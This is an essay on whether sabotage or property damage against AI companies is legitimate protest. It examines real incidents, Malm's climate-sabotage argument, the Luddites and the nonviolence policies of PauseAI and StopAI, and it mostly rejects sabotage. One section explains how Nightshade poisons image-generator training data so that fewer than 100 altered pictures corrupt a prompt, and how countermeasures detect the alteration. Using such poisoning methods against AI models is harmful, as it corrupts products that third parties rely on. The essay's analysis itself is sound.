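# Is sabotage or property damage against AI companies ever a legitimate form of protest?

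## What counts as sabotage, and what has been done to AI companies so far?

Sabotage is deliberately damaging or disrupting equipment, buildings or data to stop or hinder an activity. Workers have used it against employers, resistance movements against occupying armies, and climate activists against fossil fuel companies. Since 2024, crowds and small groups in North America and Europe have also burned driverless taxis, smashed the windows of AI offices and attacked the building sites of data centres, which house the computers that AI systems run on. Some of these people objected to AI, while others objected to immigration raids, the war in Gaza or the amount of electricity data centres use, and AI companies' property was within reach. A few writers and militants defend such acts, but the organisations that warn most loudly about the dangers of AI reject them.

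Property damage overlaps with sabotage but is not the same thing. It means any deliberate harm to things rather than people, whatever the purpose. Painting a slogan on a building under construction is property damage but usually not sabotage, because the construction continues. Data poisoning, which means altering the data a company uses to train a model so that the model learns wrong associations, may be sabotage even if nothing is broken.

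The acts in the cases below run roughly from mild to severe:

- Blockade: people stand in the way of work. Nothing breaks, and the effect ends when they go home.
- Trespass: people enter or occupy a site against the owner's wishes, at some risk to themselves and to whoever has to remove them.
- Graffiti: the owner has to pay for cleaning.
- Vandalism: windows, vehicles or structures need repair or replacement.
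- Arson: nobody who starts a fire can be sure where it will stop, and firefighters have to go near it.

This ranks acts by damage and danger, which don't reliably predict financial cost. For example, a long blockade can cost a builder far more than a broken window.

Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent law-breaking for a political end by people who accept arrest, such as protesters who sit down at a gate and wait for the police. Uncivil disobedience is principled law-breaking that is covert, destructive, or done by people who try to escape punishment. Nearly all sabotage is uncivil in this sense.

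### Lawful, justified, effective

People can argue about whether an attack was "legitimate" without noticing that they are using the word differently, to mean lawful, morally right, or effective at winning support. From here on, the word means morally justified. Whether the act was legal and whether it worked are separate questions, though the answers may bear on the moral one.

A case from Ohio shows that whether property damage is legal, morally justified or effective are separate questions. In 2026 the authorities there accused a man of destroying a camera made by Flock Safety, a company whose cameras read the number plates of passing cars for police departments. A grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial, reportedly declined to indict him. That decision is not an acquittal, and it did not change the law on criminal damage. The jurors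 may have doubted the evidence or disliked the cameras, but grand juries deliberate in secret. Even if they disliked the cameras, a moral argument would still have to explain what was wrong with using the camera and what else the man could have tried. Whether destroying it worked depends on whether the town gave up its cameras or ordered a new one.

### Is damage to things violence?

Police and politicians tend to call destructive protest violent, and activists tend to deny that it is. On the narrow view, violence can be done only to people, or perhaps also to animals. A window can't feel anything, and its owner can replace it. Using the same word for throwing a brick through a window and throwing one at somebody's head obscures the most important moral difference between them.

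Defenders of the wide view hold that an act counts as violent if it is forceful and destructive. The American philosopher Robert Audi, in a 1971 essay on the meaning of violence, included the vigorous destruction of property in his definition. Ordinary usage partly supports him, but a better argument is that people live in and depend on property. Few people would call burning down a family's house nonviolent, even if the family was out.

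People arguing over whether property damage is violence tend to overlook Martin Luther King's position. Writing about the American riots of 1967, King was willing to call attacks on property violence, but he still distinguished them from attacks on people. "A life is sacred," he wrote, whereas property "has no personal being". This seems about right, partly because deciding whether an act is violent settles less than either side hopes. If smashing a server is violence, it cannot be civil disobedience, but it might still be justified, as force in self-defence can be. A non-violent act can also be badly wrong, such as deleting a hospital's records, which involves no force. For the cases that follow, it is more useful to ask who was hurt and who could have been.

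### Robotaxis

On 10 February 2024, a crowd celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown vandalised and burned a car belonging to Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. The car was empty and the fire injured no one. No group claimed responsibility or gave a reason. Robotaxis were controversial in San Francisco at the time because a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise had dragged a pedestrian along the street the previous October. But it is at least as plausible that the crowd would have burned any car that drove into it.

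In June 2025, people burned several more Waymos in Los Angeles during protests against federal immigration raids. If AI was a motive at all, it was because of the cars' cameras. A Waymo films the street as it drives, and police can ask the company for the footage, so a protester who fears the police has a reason to dislike the car. It is hard to know how many people in the crowd had this in mind. The fires count as attacks on AI companies' property, but they are weak evidence of a protest against AI.

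### The Berlin blackout

The Berlin arson of January 2026 presents the reverse difficulty, because the attackers named AI as an enemy but most of the people who suffered were not in the AI business.

On 3 January a fire cut power to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses in south-west Berlin, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*. Around 10,000 of the households had power again within a day. Most of the rest waited until 7 January, in what was reportedly the city's longest blackout since the Second World War. Some hospitals and schools ran on emergency generators. The Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group), an anarchist network that has claimed acts of sabotage since 2011, took responsibility. In its statement, the group named the fossil fuel economy and "energy-guzzling" technologies such as AI as its targets, and described the arson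 as socially useful.

In the statement, the group also apologised to poorer residents, saying they were not the intended targets, but offered little sympathy to the owners of villas in the district. Five days later, the group expressed regret in a second statement, saying it would have chosen a warmer time of year had it known the full consequences. The apology is strange because the group conceded that it had not foreseen how a power cut in January would affect residents, yet regretted only the timing.

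Berlin's mayor, Kai Wegner, called the attack terrorism, and federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation on 6 January. Computer Weekly reported in the following weeks that German police had never identified or arrested a member of the group. A third letter then appeared, from people who said they were the group's original members from 2011. They disowned the attack, saying their own targets had been German military deployments and arms exports, never ordinary people's basic services. Nobody can verify who wrote any of the three letters.

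Mauro Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, counts at least 13 attacks by the Vulkangruppe on technology infrastructure. Lubrano, who studies political violence at the University of Bath, regards a 2024 attack on Tesla's car factory outside Berlin as the most prominent before the blackout. It stopped production for several days, and Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros. Earlier attacks had also cut off power to the public, as the Berlin blackout did. In Grenoble in 2022, saboteurs who said they were targeting two microelectronics and semiconductor firms cut the power to thousands of people and hundreds of businesses. A 2025 attack aimed at a technology park in Berlin's Adlershof district left tens of thousands of households without electricity for days. After Grenoble and Adlershof, people who attack a company through the grid it shares with everyone else should expect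 to cut off other people's power too.

In November 2025, an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at a data centre in Meudon, near Paris, run by the American company Equinix. The cell accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide for working with the firms that develop AI for border control and for weapons used in Gaza.

### One building site in Amsterdam

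A building site in the west of Amsterdam is the most instructive case because activists have targeted it three times in six months, by different means. The developer Pure DC is building a €1 billion, 78-megawatt data centre there and has leased all of it to Microsoft. The Netherlands banned the largest, "hyperscale" data centres in 2022. Critics say the project avoids the ban because on paper it is three smaller data centres (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam*). If they are right, this matters for the moral argument, because opponents can say that they already won the law they wanted and the developer found a way around it.

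In June 2026 dozens of activists occupied and blockaded the Microsoft data centre construction site, according to Dagblad010's *Tientallen actievoerders op bouwplaats Microsoft-datacentrum* (2026). In July members of the Dutch branch of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group better known for blocking roads, came at night and tried to damage the foundations to delay construction. Drimble's *Extinction Rebellion saboteert bouwplaats datacenter voor Microsoft in Amsterdam* (2026) summarises a report from the newspaper NRC in which the group admitted that this was harsher than its usual actions and said it was necessary.

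The group's spokesman, Martijn Dekker, tied the climate crisis to what he called Israel's genocide of the Palestinians and to "the destructive effects of AI". The quotation comes from *Dutch climate agitators attack future Microsoft data center* (2026), an article in Human Events, a conservative American outlet unsympathetic to the group. The article also reports Pure DC's reply that the action had no impact on construction and that the company would seek charges. Neither report mentions an injury.

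This was sabotage by any definition, at least in intent. The people who carried it out acted in secret, but, oddly, their organisation published a statement and provided a named spokesman. It is unclear whether the sabotage caused any physical damage, because a builder has reasons to understate damage and activists have reasons to exaggerate it.

The third action was much larger. On 6 November 2026 several hundred people led by the climate and justice group Geef Tegengas ("Push Back") and the environmental group Fossielvrij converged on the site, although the mayor had forbidden it. Some got in, climbed the crane and scaffolding, and hung a banner cursing AI. They sprayed slogans on the unfinished walls, and work stopped for the day, according to eNCA's *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (2026). Police arrested 218 people, kept only one overnight, and had released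 them all by the next afternoon, as the Dutch press agency ANP reported in Nieuws.nl's *Alle 218 demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij* (2026). The police alleged that protesters had forced their way in, broken things and carried off property. The data centre said it was filing complaints of trespass, criminal damage and burglary. No court had tested these allegations when the protesters were released.

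The police and a city councillor applied the word "violence" to different acts at the protest. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* uses the word in its headline, following a police statement that some of the group entered the site "with violence". Riot police used batons and pepper spray. Anke Bakker, who leads the Party for the Animals on the city council, was shocked by accounts of police violence against people and wanted to raise them with the mayor, according to Joop's *Groot protest tegen bouw Microsoft-datacenter Amsterdam, ME gebruikt pepperspray*.

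The motives were as mixed as in July. Nathan Timmer of Geef Tegengas told the press agency AFP that the centre would use as much energy as all of Amsterdam's households and a "ridiculous amount of water", and that it would serve AI warfare and the "genocide" in Gaza. ABC News' *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam* (2026) reports that Timmer also mentioned surveillance and "AI slop", or worthless machine-made content, to a local broadcaster. In a statement, the group accused Microsoft of trying to win the "AI race" and maximise its profits. Gore-Langton describes the occupiers simply as pro-Palestinian activists, and notes that Microsoft has acknowledged selling cloud services and software to the Israeli military. None of the protesters quoted in these reports mentioned AI escaping human control.

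The July action was more destructive than the November occupation but, if Pure DC is right, it delayed nothing, while the occupation stopped work for a day. A day is not much on a project of this size, but the comparison suggests that damaging property and hindering work are less closely connected than defenders of sabotage might assume. Most of the protest that November weekend involved no break-in. Organisers had announced events in 15 European countries, and outside Berlin a dozen people stood in front of a data centre.

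### Montreal

According to a preliminary police account, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at the Montreal offices of Mila, Quebec's AI institute, in mid-September 2026. Vandals also damaged a nearby building belonging to an AI company. One slogan read "burn the data centers". Officers questioned a 25-year-old woman found near the scene, then released her without conditions.

Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, repeats these facts from Canadian broadcasters but overstates them. The police described broken glass and paint, which is less than "ransack" implies. Wilkins also links the attack to growing fear of an AI doomsday and calls it a microcosm of popular feeling. But ten people are too few to show what the public feels, and a slogan about data centres could come from any of the grievances heard in Amsterdam. Mila would also be an odd target for people motivated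 by fear of doom, because it is a research institute whose founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could escape human control.

### People who want technology destroyed

Some militants have attacked the people behind technology as well as its buildings. Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician whom the press called the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 in a bombing campaign that ran from 1978 until his arrest in 1996. In a manifesto published in 1995, he called for a revolution against the whole industrial system and argued that reform was hopeless because nobody could remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones.

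Individualists Tending Toward the Wild, an eco-extremist network that emerged in 2011, brought similar ideas to Latin America. According to Lubrano, it killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico that year and delivered a parcel bomb in 2017 to the home of the head of Codelco, the Chilean copper company. The network claimed responsibility for 48 attacks before its activity declined.

These are the clearest examples of what Lubrano calls anti-technology extremism, the belief that technology as a whole must be destroyed, by violence if needed. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) explains that people who hold this belief see technology as a self-sustaining "mega-machine" in which every part supports the others and human beings are cogs. They attack researchers and executives to set an example for others to copy, and power grids and data centres to bring the machine's collapse nearer. AI attracts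 both kinds of attack because it has become the most visible part of the machine. Lubrano places the April 2026 attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a shooting in Indianapolis the same month in this pattern, but notes that neither seems tied to an established network.

Lubrano believes that such violence has been quietly escalating in recent years, and that the number of people and groups with extremist anti-technology views has been rising for about fifteen years. He may be right, but the evidence is thin. As he acknowledges, there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, and existing databases file them under headings like "anarchist" or "environmentalist". He cites Europol figures, in which left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46 percent of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26 percent in 2024 and 36 percent in 2025. These figures don't show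 a steady rise, and they are shares of all terrorist attacks rather than counts of attacks on technology. Lubrano adds that most of these left-wing and anarchist attacks hit property and infrastructure and seldom cause casualties.

Above all, Lubrano argues that governments should not confuse these extremists with people who want technology regulated. Fears about jobs, the environment, surveillance or extinction are widespread, and most people who have them stay within the law. Even some people who want to dismantle the technological system want to do so by legal or nonviolent means. Treating all of them as a security threat would be unjust, and Lubrano thinks it would also backfire by confirming the extremists' claim that the system watches and represses its critics.

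The distinction is sound, but it sorts people by both their aims and their methods, and the Amsterdam saboteurs fall between the categories. The Vulkangruppe's statement calls for sabotage of power grids, data centres, the chip industry, yachts and golf courses, and might pass for anti-technology extremism. Extinction Rebellion wanted to stop one data centre from being built. The more serious defenders of sabotage have in mind a person who damages a building site for an aim that a city council might vote for, rather than Kaczynski.

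## Do the arguments for climate sabotage and machine-breaking apply to AI?

Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar and activist, is the best-known defender of this kind of sabotage. In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), Malm argues that the climate movement should damage or destroy the machinery that extracts and burns fossil fuels. Anyone who wants to justify wrecking a data centre is likely to borrow from this argument, so this section considers which parts of it still hold when the target is AI.

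### Malm's argument

Malm's first premise is that fossil fuels do immense harm. Burning them already kills people, mostly in countries that emitted very little, such as Dominica, the Caribbean island that Hurricane Maria devastated in 2017. When Malm weighs pipelines and diggers against climate breakdown, he says the weight of climate breakdown "must tend towards the infinite", because everything else people value depends on a habitable planet.

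The second premise is that peaceful means have failed. Malm joined the protests at the first UN climate summit, in Berlin in 1995. By the time he wrote the book, yearly emissions had risen by about 60 percent. Three waves of peaceful protest, each larger than the last, had not slowed the growth of fossil fuel infrastructure. Malm concludes that governments and investors will not be persuaded to change. He still calls mass peaceful protest the main way forward, but he wants a militant wing alongside it.

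Malm argues from history that sabotage works. He says that movements now remembered as peaceful had militant wings that helped them win, and cites the suffragettes and the struggle against apartheid. Researchers disagree about how much such wings contribute.

Malm grants that destroying property is violence, since most people would call it that. But like King, he puts it in a different moral category from hurting people. His one exception is things people need to live. He thinks poisoning a village's groundwater or burning a family's last olive trees comes close to attacking the people who depend on them.

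The last premise is that sabotage can deter investors. Malm argues that saboteurs would need to damage only enough new machinery to make investors fear for their money, and that this pressure should eventually force governments to ban new fossil fuel projects and retire old ones. He calls it a pipe dream that saboteurs could solve the crisis on their own. In The Berliner's interview *Andreas Malm*, he praises a raid on a Canadian pipeline site because politicians complained that it would scare off investment. He also says that sabotage "has to be precise" and that a handful of people can't achieve much with it.

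### Would it backfire?

In *Should Environmental Activists Sabotage Fossil Fuel Infrastructure?*, a pair of essays from January 2022, Malm and Sherrell hardly disagree about the ethics. Daniel Sherrell, an American climate organiser, thinks that destroying fossil fuel infrastructure would be a duty if it were likely to cool the planet by even a few tenths of a degree, but he doesn't think it would. He expects that both parties and the mainstream press in the United States would condemn a sabotage campaign, and that a single injury would make the condemnation far worse. If energy bills rose, working families would blame the movement. Young organisers would spend decades in prison, and the authorities would crush the campaign before it noticeably reduced emissions. Sherrell also denies that peaceful methods have failed, since the warming expected by 2100 fell from as much as 6°C in 2009 to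 just under 3°C by 2022.

Malm's essay replies to a Guardian editorial that raised similar worries. He argues that committed climate deniers can't be persuaded, so nobody should choose tactics to please them. He expects the public to become more sympathetic to sabotage as disasters get worse. He accepts that some activists will go to prison, as in every struggle against powerful interests, but he thinks they should run from the police instead of waiting for arrest.

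The point about deniers doesn't address Sherrell's fear of losing Democrats and families worried about their bills. The point about worsening disasters is better, but it is a prediction. Malm then imagines a crowd burning down an oil company's headquarters and asks who could object. Firefighters might, since the fire could endanger them, and burning down a building doesn't seem precise. Malm also has critics on the left. In *Is Sabotage a Pipe Dream?*, Battistoni (2022) calls it "oddly comforting" to think that sabotage would succeed where existing movements have failed.

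### When uncivil disobedience is justified

Malm has no exact test for when sabotage is permissible. In *Civil and Uncivil Disobedience*, the philosopher Candice Delmas (2026) sets out tests drawn from the ethics of self-defence. An act must be necessary, meaning that no less harmful course would avert the threat. Judging this requires estimating how likely the act is to work and whom else it might hurt. The act must also be proportionate, meaning that the harm it does isn't excessive compared with the harm it prevents, although harm to those responsible for the threat counts for less. Delmas defends some uncivil disobedience but says there can be no blanket defence of it, and that each type of act, and each act in its setting, needs its own justification.

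Delmas also reports an argument that sabotage can be fairer than civil disobedience. A roadblock burdens drivers who did little to cause global warming and can't change climate policy, while sabotage can limit the burden to the company responsible. This is a good argument when the damage stays with the company, but it fails when bystanders suffer too, as in the Berlin blackout.

Dylan Manson (2024), in *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism*, argues that saboteurs in a democracy who stop something the law allows are forcing their view on everyone else, which is acceptable only when they defend a value that nobody is entitled to reject, such as basic human rights. He also requires a reasonable chance of success, because "futile defense is no defense at all". His main example is Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, who damaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline and its construction machinery. By one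 estimate, they caused about $6 million of damage and delayed the oil by two months. Reznicek was sentenced to eight years in prison and Montoya to six. Manson suggests that a single act might count as part of a promising long-term strategy. That is reasonable if the strategy exists, but the same argument could excuse almost any failure.

*Not just war* (2026), a philosophy paper written partly against Malm, disputes the analogy with defence. It argues that the dominant modern theory of just war cannot justify violent climate protest.

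### The Luddites

The Luddites are an older precedent for resisting AI than the climate movement. They were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 and signed their threats with the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. In Nottinghamshire, knitters smashed the frames of employers who cut rates or made cheap, shoddy stockings. The knitters earned their living on the stocking frame, which was more than two centuries old, and did not object to the machine itself. In Yorkshire, skilled trimmers of woollen cloth broke the machines that did their work, and in Lancashire, weavers attacked mills with power looms.

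In *Blood in the datacenter*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke describes how the Luddite campaign worked. Luddites usually sent an owner an anonymous warning and raided the workshop if the owner ignored it. Their neighbours protected them so well that huge rewards for informers went unclaimed for a long time. The government made machine-breaking a capital crime and sent 12,000 troops. After Luddites murdered the mill owner William Horsfall in 1812, magistrates in Yorkshire made mass arrests, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. The last big raid, in 1816, was on the Loughborough lace factory of John Heathcoat, who carried on making lace by machine in Devon.

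The Luddites had some success, but mechanisation went ahead. Goedecke mentions factories that owners never built, machines they put off installing for years, and hosiers who paid bonuses to keep their frames safe. The Luddites also had a much stronger claim to have run out of peaceful means than most people who oppose a data centre today. Most of them could not vote, the law banned trade unions, and the House of Commons passed a bill to regulate the knitting trade, but the House of Lords rejected it in 1812.

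Neo-Luddites today defend the Luddites and resistance to technology imposed on workers and communities. Two of their main books are *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) by the media scholar Gavin Mueller and *Blood in the Machine* (2023) by the journalist Brian Merchant. Goedecke reads both as urging people to follow the Luddites' example against AI, but that need not mean breaking machines. Merchant mostly defends the machine-breakers of the past. His models for the present are gig workers who organise and the Hollywood writers whose 2023 strike won limits on the use of AI. Mueller comes closer to endorsing sabotage. As a Marxist, he treats machine-breaking as a sound part of workers' politics long after 1816, and he wants a politics that slows technology down. But he has in mind workers acting together against the machines they work with, which doesn't obviously cover an outsider who damages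 a building site.

The milder version of the Luddite argument doesn't require breaking machines. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) cites Merchant and proposes limits on monitoring workers, rules about where AI may replace human decision-makers, and more democratic control.

Goedecke argues that Luddism is a poor model for opponents of AI. The Luddites belonged to close-knit trades and had specific demands, such as better piece rates, while opponents of AI are scattered and have many different complaints. The employers who threatened the Luddites' jobs were also local, so the Luddites could confront them. Most importantly, the Luddites could win locally. A weaver whose employer gave up a machine kept his job for a while, but a town that keeps out a data centre saves nobody's job, because a data centre on another continent can do the same work.

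This seems right about jobs, but it is less convincing about noise, water and electricity bills, where the harm is local and the neighbours already know each other and can ask for something specific.

### An unfinished data centre

Suppose somebody gets into an empty, half-built data centre at night and does enough damage to delay its opening by a month. Nobody is hurt, and no neighbour loses power or water. These assumptions favour the saboteur, who could not have been sure of any of them beforehand.

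Suppose also that the saboteur lives nearby and objects to what the centre will do to the area. In some ways, Malm's argument fits this case better than it fits climate change. The building is the source of the harm, so the target is precise. If the developer gave up, the local problem would be solved, whereas stopping a pipeline would not solve climate change.

The harm is much smaller, though. Higher bills and constant noise can make life miserable, but planning rules, tariffs and compensation exist to deal with such harms. Water could be different. If a centre really threatened to dry up wells that people depend on, residents could use Malm's exception for the necessities of life against the developer. Job losses give the weakest grounds, for Goedecke's reason.

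Peaceful opposition is working, which is the larger difficulty for these arguments. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data center projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, compared with $152 billion in all of 2025 (Data Center Watch, *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*). Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in a single quarter. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria, and Maine came within one House vote of passing the first. Opponents have also used lawsuits and elections.

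Data Center Watch's summary doesn't separate blocked projects from delayed ones, and a delayed centre may open a year later. The group is an initiative of the AI security firm 10a Labs, according to S&P Global, which also reports that many projects are still going ahead. But even if only a small part of the $130 billion is permanently lost, lawful opponents have created the risk for investors that Malm hoped saboteurs would create. In one quarter, and without anyone having to go to prison, neighbours with petitions and lawyers held up investment worth more than a hundred times what the 2024 attack cost Tesla.

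A national count doesn't help a town that lost, but losing a vote is different from having no way to be heard. A defender of sabotage needs a case where residents had no ordinary way to oppose the site, for example because officials approved it in secret or courts refused to hear them. Amsterdam comes closer than most cases, because opponents there accuse the developer of evading an existing ban. But regulators and courts could test that accusation, and the open occupation seems to have delayed work at least as much as the covert sabotage did, so it is hard to call the sabotage necessary.

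### The same building, and extinction

A saboteur who lives far away might instead believe that AI will soon escape human control and kill everyone. Compared with eight billion deaths, the local objections and the loss of a building hardly matter. If the belief is true, Malm's premise about scale applies more strongly to AI than to the climate.

The argument from the scale of the harm may justify too much. If the harm to be prevented is close to infinite, it outweighs injuries and deaths as easily as property damage, so its scale can't explain why a saboteur should stop at property. Malm needs a separate reason. He distinguishes morally between things and people, but when The Berliner asked him about armed struggle, his answer was mostly practical. He said that taking up arms would be disastrous for the climate movement at present, and that some of this might change in fifty years if mass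 death came on a different scale. Someone who expects AI to end the world within five years could conclude that the exception already applies.

The saboteur's belief that AI is dangerous is also more disputed than the link between carbon dioxide and warming. But people may defend themselves even when they are uncertain of the danger. Delmas cites the philosopher Helen Frowe, who holds that a person who reasonably but mistakenly believes her life is in danger can be permitted to use force. Many serious researchers think that AI could cause human extinction, so the fear can be reasonable. But the saboteur also needs a reasonable belief that damaging a particular building will help, and the danger of AI is not evidence that it will.

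Manson's condition about democracy also applies here. The saboteur meets part of it, because everyone has a right to life and no one is entitled to reject that value. But the public disputes the forecast that AI endangers lives. Acting on that forecast by force still takes the decision away from everyone else, including people who have studied the same evidence and expect AI to save lives.

The link between the building and the harm is also weaker than in the climate case. A pipeline shut for two months carries no oil in that time, and although other suppliers may make up some of the difference, burning less oil means somewhat less warming. Extinction, unlike warming, can't be partly prevented. If one company's computers are out of action, the company can rent others, or a rival can build the dangerous system a little later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, argues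 that slowing one company doesn't reduce the risk in proportion. A month's delay could matter if governments were about to agree on a halt, but a saboteur couldn't know this.

The success of local opposition is a weaker argument against sabotage here. A county that turns down a data centre may only send it to the next county, so someone who fears extinction can fairly say that these victories don't reduce the danger. They need national laws and treaties, and may think there isn't time to wait 25 years, as Malm did, before concluding that peaceful means have failed. But sabotage also only moves the problem elsewhere unless it pushes governments to act, and Malm says that states would have to carry out the transition. Sherrell's objection therefore applies again, because voters and officials might respond to a wrecked building by guarding data centres rather than restricting AI. Malm's answer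 is that visible disasters will win public support, which is of little use to people who think the first real AI disaster could cause extinction.

A saboteur can't justify the damage by combining the certainty of the local harm with the size of the extinction harm. The damage might bring a month without noise, which is a small benefit, but it almost certainly won't bring the enormous benefit of survival.

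### Poisoned pictures

Artists who alter their own pictures are practising the mildest form of sabotage, if it is sabotage at all. Companies train image generators on pictures they collect from the internet, usually without asking. A user can train a generator further on a few works by one artist and produce passable imitations. Researchers at the University of Chicago have built two free tools in response.

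Glaze, a program that Shawn Shan and colleagues presented in 2023, masks an artist's style. It picks a very different style, such as an abstract one for a painter of realistic portraits. It then makes many changes to the picture, each too small to bother a human viewer, that together move an AI model's internal description of it towards the other style. A model trained on the altered portraits learns the wrong style, so its imitations look wrong. More than a thousand artists judged the results and rated the protection successful more than 92 percent of the time, and more than 85 percent when the imitator used countermeasures.

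Nightshade, from the same laboratory, is more aggressive because it changes what a model learns about a subject. An altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to people, but the features a model extracts from it resemble those of a cat. If a company trains a model on enough such pictures captioned "dog", the model starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. Shan and colleagues found in 2024 that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt the output for a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. So few are enough because even a model trained on billions of pictures has relatively few for any one word. The damage also spread to related words, such as "puppy", and attacks on many subjects at once made the model worse in general.

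Later work suggests that neither protection lasts. Robert Hönig and colleagues (2024) found that simple, widely available image processing removed much of the protection from Glaze and similar tools. In 2025, Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, which detected pictures altered by Nightshade with 99.98 percent accuracy and could remove much of the alteration. Artists are at a disadvantage because they can't update a picture that somebody has already copied, and the copier can wait for a better tool.

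One can argue that this is self-defence, because the pictures belong to the artist, who enters nobody's building and touches nobody's computer. The pictures harm only companies that take them without asking, since those that ask first can have clean copies. Banks put dye in bundles of notes for much the same reason, and few people would call that sabotage. Nightshade's makers say they want to make unlicensed training more expensive, so that paying artists becomes the better choice. Malm makes the same argument about investors, except that his method involves breaking machinery.

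The case for calling it sabotage rests mainly on Nightshade. Its users hide a defect in pictures they publish, hoping it will damage somebody else's product. The damage can reach people who took nothing, such as a customer who asks for a picture of a dog or a university group that collects pictures to build a tool for blind people. Collecting the pictures may also be lawful in some countries, in which case anyone who compares the collector to a robber is assuming the wrongdoing that the artist has to prove.

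Glaze mainly stops a model from learning one person's style, so it would be odd to call it sabotage. Nightshade does fit the definition, because it deliberately disrupts data to hinder an activity, but an act can be both sabotage and self-defence. Nightshade comes closer to passing Delmas's tests than damage to a building site does, because the harm is small, falls mainly on those who take the pictures for training, and puts nobody in physical danger. Its weak point is its chance of success, though a defence that takes the artist a few minutes and endangers nobody can be justified with a lower chance of success than one that risks a fire. The justification covers only artists protecting their own work, not somebody who floods the internet with thousands of poisoned pictures made for the purpose or alters a hospital's collection of scans.

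## Why do the groups most worried about AI reject sabotage?

PauseAI and StopAI are the two best-known protest groups that campaign against AI because they think it could kill everyone. Both rule out sabotage, even though the danger they describe is far greater than the harm a noisy data centre does to its neighbours. They disagree about whether protesters may break the law at all.

### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 to demand a halt to the development of the most advanced AI systems. Holly Elmore leads a separate American organisation, PauseAI US (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*).

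People who join a PauseAI protest accept the group's code of conduct. They promise to stay nonviolent, obey the law, cooperate with the police and report anyone who breaks the code. The promise to obey the law rules out damaging other people's property, though the code doesn't mention property. Its reason for nonviolence is strategic: violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message".

PauseAI US is stricter still. Its volunteers sign an agreement to be nonviolent and law-abiding. Organisers check the signs people bring and turn some away, for example if a picture of blood might seem to hint at violence. One volunteer is assigned to keep the pavement clear. In a November 2025 statement, the group said its mission was to deliver "a moral message, never a threat".

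PauseAI also has a moral reason, which it set out after somebody attacked Sam Altman's home in April 2026. *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* says the group rejects personal attacks because they are unethical, not because they fail to help the cause. This reason applies less clearly to breaking the windows of an empty building, so there PauseAI has to rely on its commitment to democratic means. It wants citizens, politicians and companies to agree on a pause, and it thinks they will do so only if they trust each other. A saboteur could reply that the companies never asked for anyone's agreement before they started building AI. PauseAI answers that peaceful campaigning is already persuading some politicians and that a pause is "entirely achievable". If that is wrong, its case against damaging an empty building becomes weaker, but its moral objection to attacking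 people is unaffected.

### StopAI

StopAI exists because PauseAI refused to let two activists break the law. Sam Kirchner had been organising protests under the name No AGI. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) PauseAI US worked with him on a lawful protest outside OpenAI in February 2024. Guido Reichstadter had a long record of civil disobedience, including climbing a bridge in Washington in 2022 to protest for abortion rights. The two men wanted to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Kirchner and Reichstadter launched StopAI later in 2024 to demand a permanent worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

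StopAI allows civil disobedience such as illegal blockades but rules out sabotage, because it counts property damage as violence. A protest group has practical reasons to draw the line there. Guards may use force to protect a building, and people who see smashed glass are unlikely to care how the group defines violence.

Between October 2024 and February 2025, StopAI members repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police arrested several of them. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* quotes a defence of these blockades that appeals to a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to life. That argument might also justify breaking a door, as it would if people were trapped inside a burning house. StopAI rejects sabotage because of its separate commitment to nonviolence.

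In November 2025, according to StopAI's statement, Kirchner assaulted another member who had refused to give him access to the group's funds, and made statements renouncing nonviolence. The member feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. StopAI said it kept him away from the money, told the police and expelled him. Later on the day of the alleged assault, he met the group, accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. Members were still in touch with him on the evening of 20 November, but he had disappeared by the next morning.

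That day, 21 November, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors. A message to employees said that a man from StopAI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm" to them, WIRED reported, and a caller had told the police that a man was making threats near the company's offices. Someone alleged on the police radio that he might have bought weapons. A senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of an active threat. StopAI knew of no specific threat but warned the major AI companies. Kirchner was also due in court that day over the blockades, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest when he failed to appear, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*. No court has tested the allegations about the assault or the threats. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

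The group acted quickly against one of its own founders, but its statement was less careful than its actions. It ended with a message to Kirchner, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." One reader on a forum for effective altruists thought this was badly misjudged on a day when hundreds of people feared an attack. A pledge of nonviolence lets a group expel someone who breaks it, but the group can't control what that person does next.

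Reichstadter went to jail in early December 2025, accused of violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI. StopAI later said it had removed both founders during 2025, and five people now lead the group. One of them, Valerie Sizemore, told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters even more after the attack on Altman's home because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

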